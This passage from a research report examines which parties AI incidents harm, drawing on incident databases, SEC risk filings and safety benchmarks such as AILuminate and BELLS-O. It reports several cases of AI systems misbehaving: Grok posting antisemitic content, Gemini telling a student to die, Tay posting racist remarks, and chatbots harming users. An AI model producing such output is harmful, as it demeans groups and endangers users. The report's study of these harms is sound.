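Text systems account for 219 of the incidents, images for 93, video for 76, audio for 49 and combinations of media for 62. Hallucination was common in text, while malicious use was the most common failure in every other medium. The medium might explain both the type of failure and who is harmed. Text output usually goes to the user, who may believe something false in it. People usually make cloned voices and fake videos for others to hear or see.

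Invented numbers show how this could produce a misleading link. Suppose that there were 200 text incidents and 300 in other media, and that the parties harmed were as follows:

| Medium | Use failures that harmed an interacting party | Development failures that harmed an interacting party |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 of 50 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Other media | 27 of 270 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
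| All | 57 of 320 (18%) | 93 of 180 (52%) |

Within each medium, the type of failure makes no difference to who is harmed. In the combined figures in the bottom row, development failures seem to harm interacting parties almost three times as often as use failures do. The harmed party mostly indicates the medium, but a policymaker who saw only the combined figures would think it indicated the type of failure.

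The real data cannot be quite like this, because malicious use harms other people by definition, in text as much as in video. Some link would almost certainly remain in text incidents alone. A better test would be to take only text incidents, leave out malicious use, and check whether hallucinations harm users more often than, say, undisclosed use does. The answer is not obvious, since in Crabill's case the same hallucination harmed a user and a third party.

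Li and colleagues do not report that comparison, or the simpler one for text alone. They have released their coding, so someone could run both, but the question is still untested. Text incidents are also not a good proxy for hallucinations, because even if all 56 hallucinations occurred in text, they would make up only about a quarter of the text incidents.

It is unclear whether the finding that most victims are outsiders applies to conversational AI, because the study does not report it separately for chatbots. More than half of the incidents involved images, video, audio or a mixture, and many of these had nothing to do with a conversation. Some text incidents were also far from ordinary chatbot use, such as the flood of poor AI-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submissions.

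### Harms that never become incidents

Li and colleagues warn that their data probably do not represent the scope or frequency of real harms. Sensational and familiar events such as deepfakes may be overreported. Li and Bickersteth add that incidents affecting celebrities and other well-resourced people may also be overreported, while privacy incidents are probably underreported. Companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during development, and people who secretly use AI at work or university try to avoid being caught.

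These biases probably inflate the share of third parties. A politician whose voice has been cloned has good reason to complain publicly, while a user who followed bad advice may be too embarrassed to report it or may never learn that it was bad. If journalists reported one in ten serious deepfakes but only one in 1,000 cases of a chatbot harming its user, 300 deepfake reports would represent 3,000 deepfakes, and 100 reports of harmed users would represent 100,000 harmed users. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the ranking of victims could be the reverse of what the databases show.

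*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that whether anyone responded to an incident depended partly on which group was harmed.

Slow harms are also missing, because both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. A user who loses the habit of thinking for themselves, becomes addicted to a companion app or drifts away from friends has no such event to report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may fall largely on users and could change the balance over time, but they chose not to guess at them.

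The 499 incidents include one case of self-harm, one of addiction, one of over-reliance and five of emotional distress. Zhang and colleagues found 304 excerpts about self-harm and suicide in forum posts about Replika alone. Excerpts can't be compared directly with incidents, and many of those users may have come to no harm. Still, someone who knew only about the 499 incidents would hardly know that companion apps posed a risk to their users.

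The data are also getting old, since Li and colleagues finished a preprint in May 2025, before the Gates, Habib and Connecticut lawsuits. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database received more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, and that deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions were both rising steadily. A scam harms somebody other than the person using the AI, while a delusion harms the user first, so it is hard to tell from this whether harm to users is becoming a larger or smaller share of the total.

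Third parties remain prominent. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 listed seven school incidents involving minors, in a cluster of cases about synthetic sexual imagery. In MIT's overview of reported incidents, the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, builds on the approach of Li and colleagues. It points out that the harmed child is often someone depicted in a synthetic image or recommended harmful content by a platform, rather than the user.

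To fill the gaps, Li and Bickersteth recommend studying users over time and setting up confidential reporting systems like those in aviation. MITRE, an American research organisation, is developing such a system. Confidentiality should help companies report mistakes, but it may help users less because they first have to realise that something has gone wrong.

### Why other studies found different victims

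In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Velázquez and colleagues reached almost the opposite result. They used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of every kind by what happened, where the harm originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of these incidents harmed the individual interacting with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious. Harms to autonomy were the most common in both studies.

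Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. This is plausible, because generative AI lets a stranger fake a politician's speech, while older systems mostly sort, score or steer the people who deal with them.

But the studies differ in other ways. One used language models for coding and the other used two people. They may also have defined "interacting" differently. If a face recognition camera wrongly matches a passer-by to a wanted criminal, the passer-by has in a sense interacted with the system, but not on purpose. Li and colleagues require intention, so they would count this person as an outsider, while a looser definition would not. Li and colleagues do not discuss whether the two studies' definitions match. A fair comparison would have one team apply one definition to both generative and older systems.

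Hutiri and colleagues show how much the definition can matter. They analysed 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving synthetic speech and gave affected people four possible roles:

| Role | Example | Interacting, as Li and colleagues define it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the system | A politician whose voice somebody clones | No |
| Interacts with the system | A police officer deceived by a synthetic caller | No, because the contact is unintentional |
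| Suffers because of the system | A family hurt when police storm their home | No |
| Excluded from the system | People whose way of speaking it erases | Only if they use it |

One study counts the police officer in a swatting attack as interacting with the system, and the other does not. The roles can also overlap. When a company uses a voice actor's recordings to build a synthetic voice, the actor is the subject of the system, and also suffers because of it if they lose work.

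Li and colleagues cite this study as support because it found that most harms did not affect the person interacting with the speech generator. The support is weaker than it looks. Hutiri and colleagues wrote that the majority of *specific harms* occur when somebody suffers because of a speech generator, but this describes the kinds of harm in their taxonomy, such as loss of income or injury, and does not count incidents or victims. Speech generators are also unusually good at impersonation, so many of their victims are likely to be people who weren't using them. The result is weak evidence about who is harmed when a chatbot gives someone bad advice in writing.

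The four roles describe victims more precisely than a division into users and everyone else, but they do not determine which mitigation is needed either. For example, voice actors and bank customers can both be subjects whose voices were taken. Some of the actors had signed contracts in 2005 or 2016, before today's generative AI, and companies later used their recordings to build synthetic voices. These actors needed companies to get their clear consent and pay them fairly. The bank customers were journalists who cloned their own voices to show that a fraudster could get past a voice check. Nobody lost money, but customers facing real fraud would need banks to stop relying on voice checks and would need cloning services to guard against misuse.

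The victim's role alone cannot distinguish a contract dispute from a bank security problem, so Hutiri and colleagues also record the intent of whoever was responsible. The companies wanted profit, and the imagined fraudster wanted to steal.

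## Harm to groups and society: Grok's antisemitic posts and company risk filings

In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts that demeaned Jews as a group. It is less clear who can complain about this kind of harm than about a company's misuse of a voice actor's recordings, because the actor can point to the recordings involved.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, answers private questions and also posts publicly on Musk's social network, X. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, a user asked Grok about someone who seemed to be celebrating the deaths of white children in Texas floods. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025), Grok pointed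 out the person's Jewish surname and wrote that Hitler "would have called it out and crushed it". It also called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI deleted posts and briefly stopped Grok from writing replies. Musk at first put much of the blame on users. Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes him as saying that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". A few days later xAI apologised and blamed its own software. In the account given by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, an update to code outside the language model had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update had also given Grok an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". It was active for 16 hours. xAI removed the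 code, and AccessWDUN, a local news site, reports that the company also took steps to block hate speech before Grok posts.

Musk described one failure mode, misuse by users, and xAI described another, a fault in development. Both may have contributed. xAI called the restored instructions unintended, but it had deliberately added the line about political incorrectness days earlier. It removed that line after the posts and put it back on July 15, so it apparently did not think the line was the main cause. Outsiders can't check whether it was, because xAI changed several things at once.

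### Who could complain

The posts demeaned Jews, including those who didn't use X. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, warned that the posts would "amplify and encourage" hostility that was already rising. If so, some of the harm would reach Jews through readers who came to share the views in the posts.

It is harder to say which individual Grok attacked. The surname seems to have come from a troll's account, and Grok attached it to a photograph of a woman whose name tag showed a different name. An annotator would probably label the target as an individual, though the incident may not have involved anyone by that name. The woman in the photograph and Jews in general were still real targets.

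The quickest official action was over posts about other people. On July 9, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting Turkey's president, its founder and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the court had both an offence and a named victim. Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission after it posted vulgar remarks about Polish politicians.

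American defamation law generally protects people whom a false statement identifies, so a remark about Jews in general would probably not give any one Jewish person a claim. The woman in the photograph might have a better claim, as might a Minnesota lawyer who said he was considering suing X after users had Grok write violent sexual fantasies about him. A group usually has to rely on the state or on an organisation that can protest on its behalf. France, for example, announced an investigation of Grok over different posts under its laws against Holocaust denial, which let the authorities act without first finding an individual victim.

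### Representational harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) calls this kind of damage representational harm. In Allmendinger and colleagues' summary, such harms reinforce unjust hierarchies among social groups.

An insult to one person does a different harm from an insult to a group, even when the words are similar. In November 2024, a 29-year-old student asked Google's Gemini about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini called him "a burden on society" and asked him to die. He said the message scared him for more than a day. If Gemini had written that old people are a burden on society, the message might not have frightened him, but it would have demeaned every old person, including those who never saw it.

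Representational harm can occur without an insult or ill will. In 2018, a researcher ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems that read emotions from faces, one of them Microsoft's. Both assigned more negative emotions to black players than to white players. A player who saw only his own score might take it for an ordinary mistake, because the bias is visible only across many faces. The biased replies in DiaSafety are closer to Grok's posts, because each contains an explicit stereotype.

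Allmendinger and colleagues code an incident as a representational harm if it involves discrimination or toxic content and mainly affects a group or society, unless the damage is economic, which Shelby and colleagues class as allocative harm. Gemini's message and Grok's posts could both be coded as toxic content, but only Grok's posts would count as representational harm, because they mainly affected a group. Coders therefore have to decide who was harmed before they can apply the category.

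### What companies tell their investors

If members of a group can rarely sue, a company may have little financial reason to mention the risk of harming them. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026 using filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They have to disclose harm to outsiders only if it could also hurt the company financially.

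The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and identified the companies that provided or used the systems. They gave each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information, and labelled it by who was most directly harmed. Then they searched 18,229 filings from 328 companies for passages that named the same risk types.

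For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check both the filings in force when the incident began and the company's next one. The message to the student counts as disclosed because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already listed "harmful content" among its AI risks. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. That incident does not count as disclosed, because Alphabet named no matching risk in its filings before or after.

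| Incidents | Risk type undisclosed both before and after |
|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 50% |
| Harming individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harming groups | 53% |
| Harming society | 78% |

One Claude model coded the incidents, and a second Claude model also coded a tenth of them. Their labels for who was harmed agreed fairly well, but two models from the same company could easily make the same mistake. A human coder's kappa with the main model was 0.92 on 100 incidents, but that pools all the labels and may hide weaker agreement on who was harmed.

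The test of disclosure was generous to companies because a general sentence about a company's AI could count. Two models reread 94 of the disclosed incidents, and each classified the filing as describing the right kind of harm in 89, though often only in a sentence of that kind. After Gemini's message to the student, Alphabet's next annual report added violations of publicity rights to its list of AI risks and kept "harmful content" unchanged.

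### Does the harmed party explain the gap?

In the table, companies seem less open about a risk when more people would suffer from it. Allmendinger and colleagues offer a plausible reason. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, seek compensation or stop using the product, all of which can cost the company money. Disinformation harms the public at large, but individuals rarely have a claim.

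But the type of risk may explain much of the gradient. Social system harms include disinformation and mass surveillance, damage to the information people share, and the concentration of power. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 98% of the 169 incidents in this category. Only 63 of these incidents harmed society as a whole, and the undisclosed share stayed near 100% whoever was harmed. The Turkish news outlets could identify themselves as harmed and measure their losses, yet Alphabet's filings still did not disclose the risk.

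How much social system harms contribute to the 78% depends on the total number of incidents that harmed society. Suppose there were 100, of which companies left 78 undisclosed, including about 62 of the 63 social system harms. Then about 16 of the other 37 would be undisclosed, or 43%. This is close to the 41% for individuals and organisations, so the type of risk would explain nearly the whole difference. If there were 200 incidents, about 94 of the other 137 would be undisclosed, or 69%, and most of the difference would remain. These totals are invented, but the researchers have released their data, so anyone can replace them with the real ones.

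Even a comparison within one risk type would not fully separate the two explanations, because the risk types partly depend on who is harmed. Under the coding rules, a malicious use of AI is fraud or targeted manipulation if it is aimed at specific victims, and disinformation if it is aimed at a population or public opinion. Companies left 42% of the first kind undisclosed and 97% of the second. Comparing within one risk type would therefore remove some of the effect it was supposed to measure.

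The mix of companies also affects the percentages. Tesla had warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance features before most of them happened. Because crashes usually injure particular people, they probably lower the undisclosed share for individuals. But a few such companies cannot explain the difference between risk types, because it also appears within a single company. Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand in 66% of its system failures, such as false information or unreliable performance, and in none of its social system harms. Comparing harmed parties within each company would be a fairer test than the percentages in the table.

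Representational harms, which by definition fall on groups or society, are the best evidence against a simple link between disclosure and who is harmed. Before 2024, companies left the risk type undisclosed in 120 of 141 such incidents (85%). Since then, they have left it undisclosed in 2 of 62 (3%). The undisclosed share for social system harms barely changed over the same period, from 99% to 96%. If companies left harms to groups or society undisclosed simply because no individual could claim for them, representational harms should have stayed undisclosed too.

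After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies began listing many AI risks at once, so this change doesn't mean that they had started to harm fewer groups or that the groups had become better able to sue. The share of companies in the study that named any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 46% two years later. Companies rarely added a risk because of their own failures. Only 6% of the first mentions of a risk type followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. A standard sentence about biased or harmful output may be enough for an incident to count as disclosed.

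The gap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. When they used seven broad domains instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the whole information environment. The researchers reasonably prefer the finer division, since a wrong answer to one customer is quite different from a public that can no longer agree on basic facts. Still, the 98% reflects both how companies word their risks and which harms they ignore.

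These percentages cover AI of every kind, including cars, warehouse robots and face recognition, so they are not estimates for chatbots. The study also leaves out private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it has no SEC filings to match them with. Grok's antisemitic posts could not be matched with a filing either, because xAI was private in July 2025.

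### Grok in SpaceX's filing

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* quotes the filing's warning that some of Grok's features could produce content people might view as "harmful, harassing, abusive, or discriminatory". PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX also told investors the features could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and a backlash from advertisers. Because the warning includes "discriminatory" content, the researchers would probably count a repeat of the 2025 posts as a disclosed risk.

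SpaceX was more specific about sexual images. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that the filing describes allegations that people used its AI to make explicit images without consent and to show children in sexualised contexts. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in one of the three incident databases, reports that SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. The people in those images are identifiable and can sue, which fits the idea that companies disclose harms in filings when somebody can make them pay. But sexual images of children are also a serious crime, so SpaceX would have had reason to mention them even if no victim had sued.

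The OECD entry lists damage to SpaceX's reputation and finances among the harms that make the case an AI incident. Company filings often mention no victim except the company itself. This was true of the relevant passages for 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company had disclosed at some point. An investor reading such a passage might learn that a faulty chatbot could bring fines, but not whom it could hurt.

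Disclosing a risk may not lead companies to protect anyone from it. For 88% of the incidents whose risks companies disclosed both beforehand and afterward, they left the relevant passage in their filings unchanged or revised it only in general terms. The product changes that Allmendinger and colleagues describe followed pressure from courts, regulators or the press. Meta, for example, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

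The researchers therefore want public authorities to impose costs for harms that individuals cannot easily take to court. The European Commission can already fine very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A fine could make harm to a group matter to investors even if no member of the group could sue. But it would work only where the law prohibits the conduct, and a law against hateful posts would not help news outlets that had lost search traffic.

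### Several harmed parties in one incident

If both sets of Grok's posts went into one record, a coder for the filing study would have to choose between Jewish people and the Turkish president as the harmed party. *From Incidents to Insights*, the 2025 study of the AI Incident Database, allowed each incident to have more than one of its eight labels for harmed parties. It found harm to the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%. These figures total 108%, so some incidents must have harmed more than one of these three parties.

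Two labels on one incident can refer to different people or to the same person. When a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies, it harmed users from the groups it attacked, other users who read the replies, and members of those groups who never used it. In that case, the labels "user" and "vulnerable" refer to different people. When an AI system harms a child at school, "vulnerable" and "public" usually refer to the same child, who is vulnerable because of their age and counts as public because they have to attend school.

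The study measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of incidents with both labels by the number with at least one. If 20 incidents had both labels and 80 had only one, the index would be 0.2, whether each of those 20 harmed two sets of people or a single child given both labels. A safeguard designer would still have to read the incidents to find out how many kinds of people needed protection.

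These labels would fit the Grok episode better than a single choice. Readers who came across the posts on X would be "participants", meaning people an AI system harms while they are doing something else, such as using social media. The politicians would be "prominent" individuals and Jews would be "vulnerable" ones. The scheme still has no label for a group as a whole, because it defines vulnerable individuals as people harmed through a protected characteristic. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) uses 5,300 incident reports to study people who belong to several groups at once, such as black women. Separate labels for race and gender may describe these people badly.

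The 2025 study also describes an earlier case much like Grok's. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic comments within a day of its release on Twitter. No regulation applied, and Microsoft responded with a blog post promising to improve the technology. When a later incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and two incidents years apart could differ for many reasons.

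Identifiable victims can get a strong response even if they aren't powerful. After somebody circulated fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings and a 14-year-old student lobbied politicians in Washington with her mother. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, although nobody had publicly identified who made them or with which tool. The girls could describe what had happened to them and ask for a specific law. Tay's and Grok's posts harmed far more people, but most of those people had no personal incident to report.

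## Harm lists organised by content, and whom they leave out

Before they release a chatbot, developers can send it thousands of dangerous requests and count how often it gives a harmful reply, rather than wait for somebody to report an incident. They need a list of hazards to decide which requests to send, and most such lists sort hazards by content.

AILuminate is a test built on a list of this kind. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI, created the test with people from Google, Meta, Nvidia and dozens of other organisations, and publishes grades for leading companies' systems.

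### How AILuminate tests a chatbot

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which has 12 hazard categories. The standard defines acceptable and unacceptable replies for each category. For example, a chatbot may describe money laundering but may not help somebody do it.

Outside suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts, half for developers to practise on and half for a confidential official test. Each half contains 1,000 prompts per category, and each prompt is a single message with no earlier conversation. Some prompts imitate a user who asks directly, and others imitate one who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The standard describes both kinds of user as "malicious or vulnerable users". This label does not show whom a bad reply would harm, because a malicious user endangers other people while a vulnerable user is in danger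 themselves.

Several language models jointly decide whether each reply violates the standard. MLCommons trained some of them on replies that people had labelled. Three people judged each of these replies, and the majority decided the label. The labellers had to say only whether a reply was unacceptable, not which category it fell under.

The grade depends on how a chatbot's percentage of violating replies compares with that of a reference system chosen from the safest small open models. A chatbot earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference system's, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference system's. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less.

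### The 12 categories by harmed party

The standard does not specify who is harmed. The last column below is this report's own interpretation of the standard's definitions, and other readers might fill in some rows differently.

| Category | Example of an unacceptable reply | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Helps plan a murder, a terrorist attack or animal abuse | Third parties, groups, society, animals |
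| Sex-related crimes | Encourages sharing intimate images without consent | Third parties |
| Child sexual exploitation | Encourages the abuse of someone under 18 | Third parties, or a user who is a child |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourages suicide, cutting or disordered eating | User |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Helps make nerve gas | Society |
| Intellectual property | Infringes somebody's copyright | Third parties |
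| Defamation | Makes a false, damaging claim about a living person | Third parties |
| Nonviolent crimes | Helps with fraud, threats or making illegal drugs | Third parties, society, sometimes the user |
| Hate | Demeans people for a sensitive characteristic | Groups |
| Privacy | Reveals somebody's address or bank details | Third parties, or the user |
| Specialised advice | Gives medical, financial, legal or voting advice without a disclaimer | User, people who depend on the user, society |
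| Sexual content | Engages in erotic chat | A user who is a child or did not want it, or nobody |

Six categories each point mainly to one kind of harmed party: sex-related crimes, self-harm, weapons, intellectual property, defamation and hate. Even these have exceptions. If somebody asked how to talk a classmate into suicide, a reply that helped would fall under self-harm but endanger the classmate rather than the user.

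The other six can harm several kinds of people. Bad medical advice may hurt the user or, as in the conversation about tuberculosis screening, the user's child. AILuminate does not test whether such advice is correct, and accepts it if a disclaimer appears anywhere in the reply. The diet plan that was dangerous for Aisha Thompson included a disclaimer, so it would probably pass.

The recoding also shows that the overall grade can hide differences in who is put at risk. Users are the main people at risk in three categories (self-harm, specialised advice and sexual content), which account for 3,000 of the 12,000 official prompts. Suppose the reference system gives violating replies to 1% of prompts. One chatbot fails only 60 prompts, all among the 3,000 that mainly endanger users. A second also fails only 60, all among the other 9,000. Both have an overall rate of 0.5% and earn "Very Good",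 although the first fails 2% of the prompts that mainly endanger users.

AILuminate also gives a grade for each category, so a reader who knew which categories mainly concern users could see this difference. But the grade for a mixed category such as privacy cannot show whom a chatbot fails. The grading also relies on the assumption that a bad reply belongs to the same category as its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a reply endorsing violence against a race could count as both hate and violent crime.

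### The same label on another list

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests filters meant to catch harmful requests and replies. Three of its 11 categories come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other eight, drawn from a review of existing lists, are harm to minors, hate speech, illegal activities, integrity and quality (such as plagiarism), physical harm, privacy, self-harm and sexual content.

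The recoding mostly works for both lists, but their sexual content categories differ. Self-harm is still classed as harm to the user, hate speech as harm to groups, and weapons of mass destruction as harm to society. AILuminate puts intimate images shared without consent under sex-related crimes, so its sexual content category mainly concerns the user. BELLS-O puts such images in the same category as ordinary pornography. A company that reported no failures on "sexual content" might therefore have protected children who use its chatbot, people in fake nude images, or both, depending on which list it used.

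Waibl and colleagues give one sample request for each category. Nine of the 11 would harm somebody other than the user, such as a colleague whose ideas the user wants to steal. Only the self-harm request clearly endangers the user. The sexual content request, about how to stay anonymous at an orgy, has no obvious victim.

BELLS-O is designed to test safeguards against misuse, and it has no category for bad medical or legal advice. A filter could therefore do very well on it and still let through replies that mislead an ordinary user.

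BELLS-O also leaves hate speech out of its test of replies. Most of its hateful prompts are statements, such as a claim that wheelchair users are faking, and Waibl and colleagues found that replies tended to agree without adding harmful information. Excluding hate speech makes sense if the danger is what a reply teaches the user, but DiaSafety counted agreement with hatred as unsafe in itself. Without hate speech, the BELLS-O reply test has no category that mainly concerns groups such as disabled people.

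### Third parties only, or users only

AIAAIC, which runs one of the two incident collections behind the study of 499 incidents, has its own harm taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harms into nine types, such as physical, psychological and reputational, and 69 specific harms. It defines a harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties".

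Abercrombie and colleagues most likely use "third parties" in this definition to mean anyone other than the people who build or run the system. If the term meant people outside the conversation, the definition would exclude users, but the taxonomy lists addiction, over-reliance and suicide, all of which can happen to users. Hutiri and colleagues report that AIAAIC's earlier definition covered both external and internal impacts.

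Markham, Remfry and colleagues take the opposite approach in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*. They reviewed academic and news sources from 2024 and 2025 and found 11 groups of harm to users, including emotional manipulation, financial exploitation, weaker critical thinking and damage to real relationships. They deliberately leave out harms to society, rights and the environment, which they say are additional to these.

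An incident can therefore fit one taxonomy and not the other. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes how people could summon Grok under someone's social media post and have it produce a fake undressed image of that person. A coder using the AIAAIC taxonomy could record this as "dignity loss" and "dehumanisation/objectification". The incident falls outside the user-only taxonomy because the person pictured may never have used Grok. That taxonomy includes exposure to sexual content, but only as a harm to users.

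A user who becomes dependent on a companion app clearly belongs in the user-only taxonomy but is a less clear case in the AIAAIC taxonomy. A coder who relied on its list of harms would record an addiction, while one who read "third parties" narrowly would record nothing.

### The AIAAIC annotation tests

Such differences should show up when several people label the same incidents. From February to April 2024, the AIAAIC working group ran nine rounds of tests and produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. The annotators were volunteers from the group writing the taxonomy. They chose harms from menus that displayed the definitions. They could record several harms per incident and marked each as actual or potential.

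After each round, the group compared answers, discussed the incidents that people had classified differently, and revised the definitions. Its software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group expected the average to rise as the taxonomy improved. Abercrombie and colleagues do not report any of these values, so it is unclear how many disagreements remained.

Even a rising alpha would have been hard to interpret, because the annotators were gaining practice and had helped write the definitions they applied. Alpha could also have risen without any improvement in the taxonomy if later rounds used easier incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had yet tested the taxonomy.

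Other projects suggest that harm is difficult to label. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the index they used, and they disagreed most about the harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate disagreement over CSET's harm labels, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

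Some AIAAIC labels already indicate who is harmed. "Personal health deterioration" applies to an individual, and "damage to public health" to a community. This works for health, but doing the same for every harm would require a long list of labels. A separate field for the harmed party is simpler, and later annotations, including those behind the counts in *AI Harmonics*, have one.

### Who is missing or hard to see

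Relatives can suffer when a chatbot harms a user. The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page lists the death of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. AILuminate's self-harm category can protect relatives like them only by protecting the user. Its defamation rule also leaves a gap, because it forbids false claims about living people and allows them about people dead for at least 25 years, but does not cover false claims about someone who died last year, which could badly hurt the family.

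AILuminate's categories cover false claims about people users mention and leaks of their private information. A plan to poison James Gates would also fall under its category for violent crimes. But if ChatGPT only encouraged his wife's suspicions, as he alleges, no category would clearly apply unless it made a verifiably false claim. Protecting people mentioned in a chat can also inconvenience users. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* page describes errors in November 2024 that reportedly came from filters for names linked to defamation lawsuits.

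Testing a chatbot's replies cannot show what happened to the people who helped train it. Abercrombie and colleagues note that large technology companies have exploited gig workers who label data, including harmful content, and contrast this with their own use of volunteers. AILuminate also needed people to read and label unsafe replies. That does not mean its contractors mistreated anyone, but the hazard list would not reveal it if they had.

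Only some lists include harm to organisations. A false claim that a company sells contaminated food would count as defamation in the AIAAIC taxonomy, which covers organisations, but not in AILuminate unless it also damaged a living person's reputation. Li and Bickersteth also include organisations among their seven harmed parties.

The AIAAIC taxonomy also covers people a service excludes, such as somebody who loses welfare benefits because of a faulty system. *Safety Nudges*, a browser tool that warns users about risky replies, leaves out unequal access by design because a single chat cannot establish it. AILuminate has a similar gap, because a chatbot that does not work in somebody's language gives no reply to grade.

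None of these lists has a category for harm to the assistant. *Safety Nudges* has a category for assistants that claim to have feelings, but it treats the claim as a risk to the user.

### Whether to add a harmed-party field

The best argument for content lists is that they are easier to turn into tests. A rater can see that a reply explains how to make nerve gas without knowing whom the gas would harm. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) pairs a safety index with a taxonomy that includes bias, manipulation and privacy. The first version of the index covers hazards such as self-harm, child safety and cyberattacks, but leaves out those three categories because the right response to bias or manipulation is a matter of judgement and privacy depends heavily on context. Asking raters to identify the harmed party would bring back some of the judgement that the index avoids.

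A content rule can also protect several parties at once. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it protects the intended victims, passers-by and the user, who might otherwise be injured or go to prison. The company needs only one rule and does not have to decide who counts as a victim. For example, AILuminate forbids help with animal abuse without settling whether an animal can be a harmed party.

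A filter that only has to block dangerous requests may not need any categories. Waibl and colleagues asked four general-purpose models to classify requests as harmful or harmless, using the same instructions with and without the list of 11 categories. Adding the list raised accuracy by 3.7 and 1.8 percentage points for two models, lowered it by 2.8 points for a third, and made no difference for the fourth. These requests were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so categories might help more with borderline ones.

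A company has to decide what its chatbot should say after it refuses a request. Someone who asks for a fatal dose of cold medicine needs crisis support, while someone who asks how to break another person's eardrum does not. Content categories are enough to tell these two requests apart. They are less useful for a request about disordered eating, which might come from someone who wants to starve themselves or from someone who wants to push a sister into doing so.

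Psychiatrists at Stanford have developed a different way to evaluate replies in AILuminate's self-harm category, based on the degree of suicidal thinking in the user's message. Ghosh and colleagues expect this method to make labels more clinically accurate. The method depends on knowing that the user is the person at risk.

Test designers could also use a harmed-party field to see whom they had left out. A count by harmed party would have shown that the BELLS-O reply test had almost nothing on groups. The field can be used alongside content labels. One AI Incident Database entry about harmful chatbot characters has the content label "exposure to toxic content" and also names the people harmed, including teenagers and people with eating disorders. A designer who saw only the content label would not know to write prompts about eating disorders.

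For a test like AILuminate, the field is easiest to fill in when someone writes the prompt. Suppliers already had to record which kind of user each prompt imitated, and they could also record everyone whom a bad reply might harm. They know what they meant by the prompt, whereas moderation filters work only from the words of a message and often miss its target. The field would still leave out data workers and people without access to a chatbot, because no prompt represents them. Finding harms to these groups requires other evidence, such as incident reports and inspections of working conditions.

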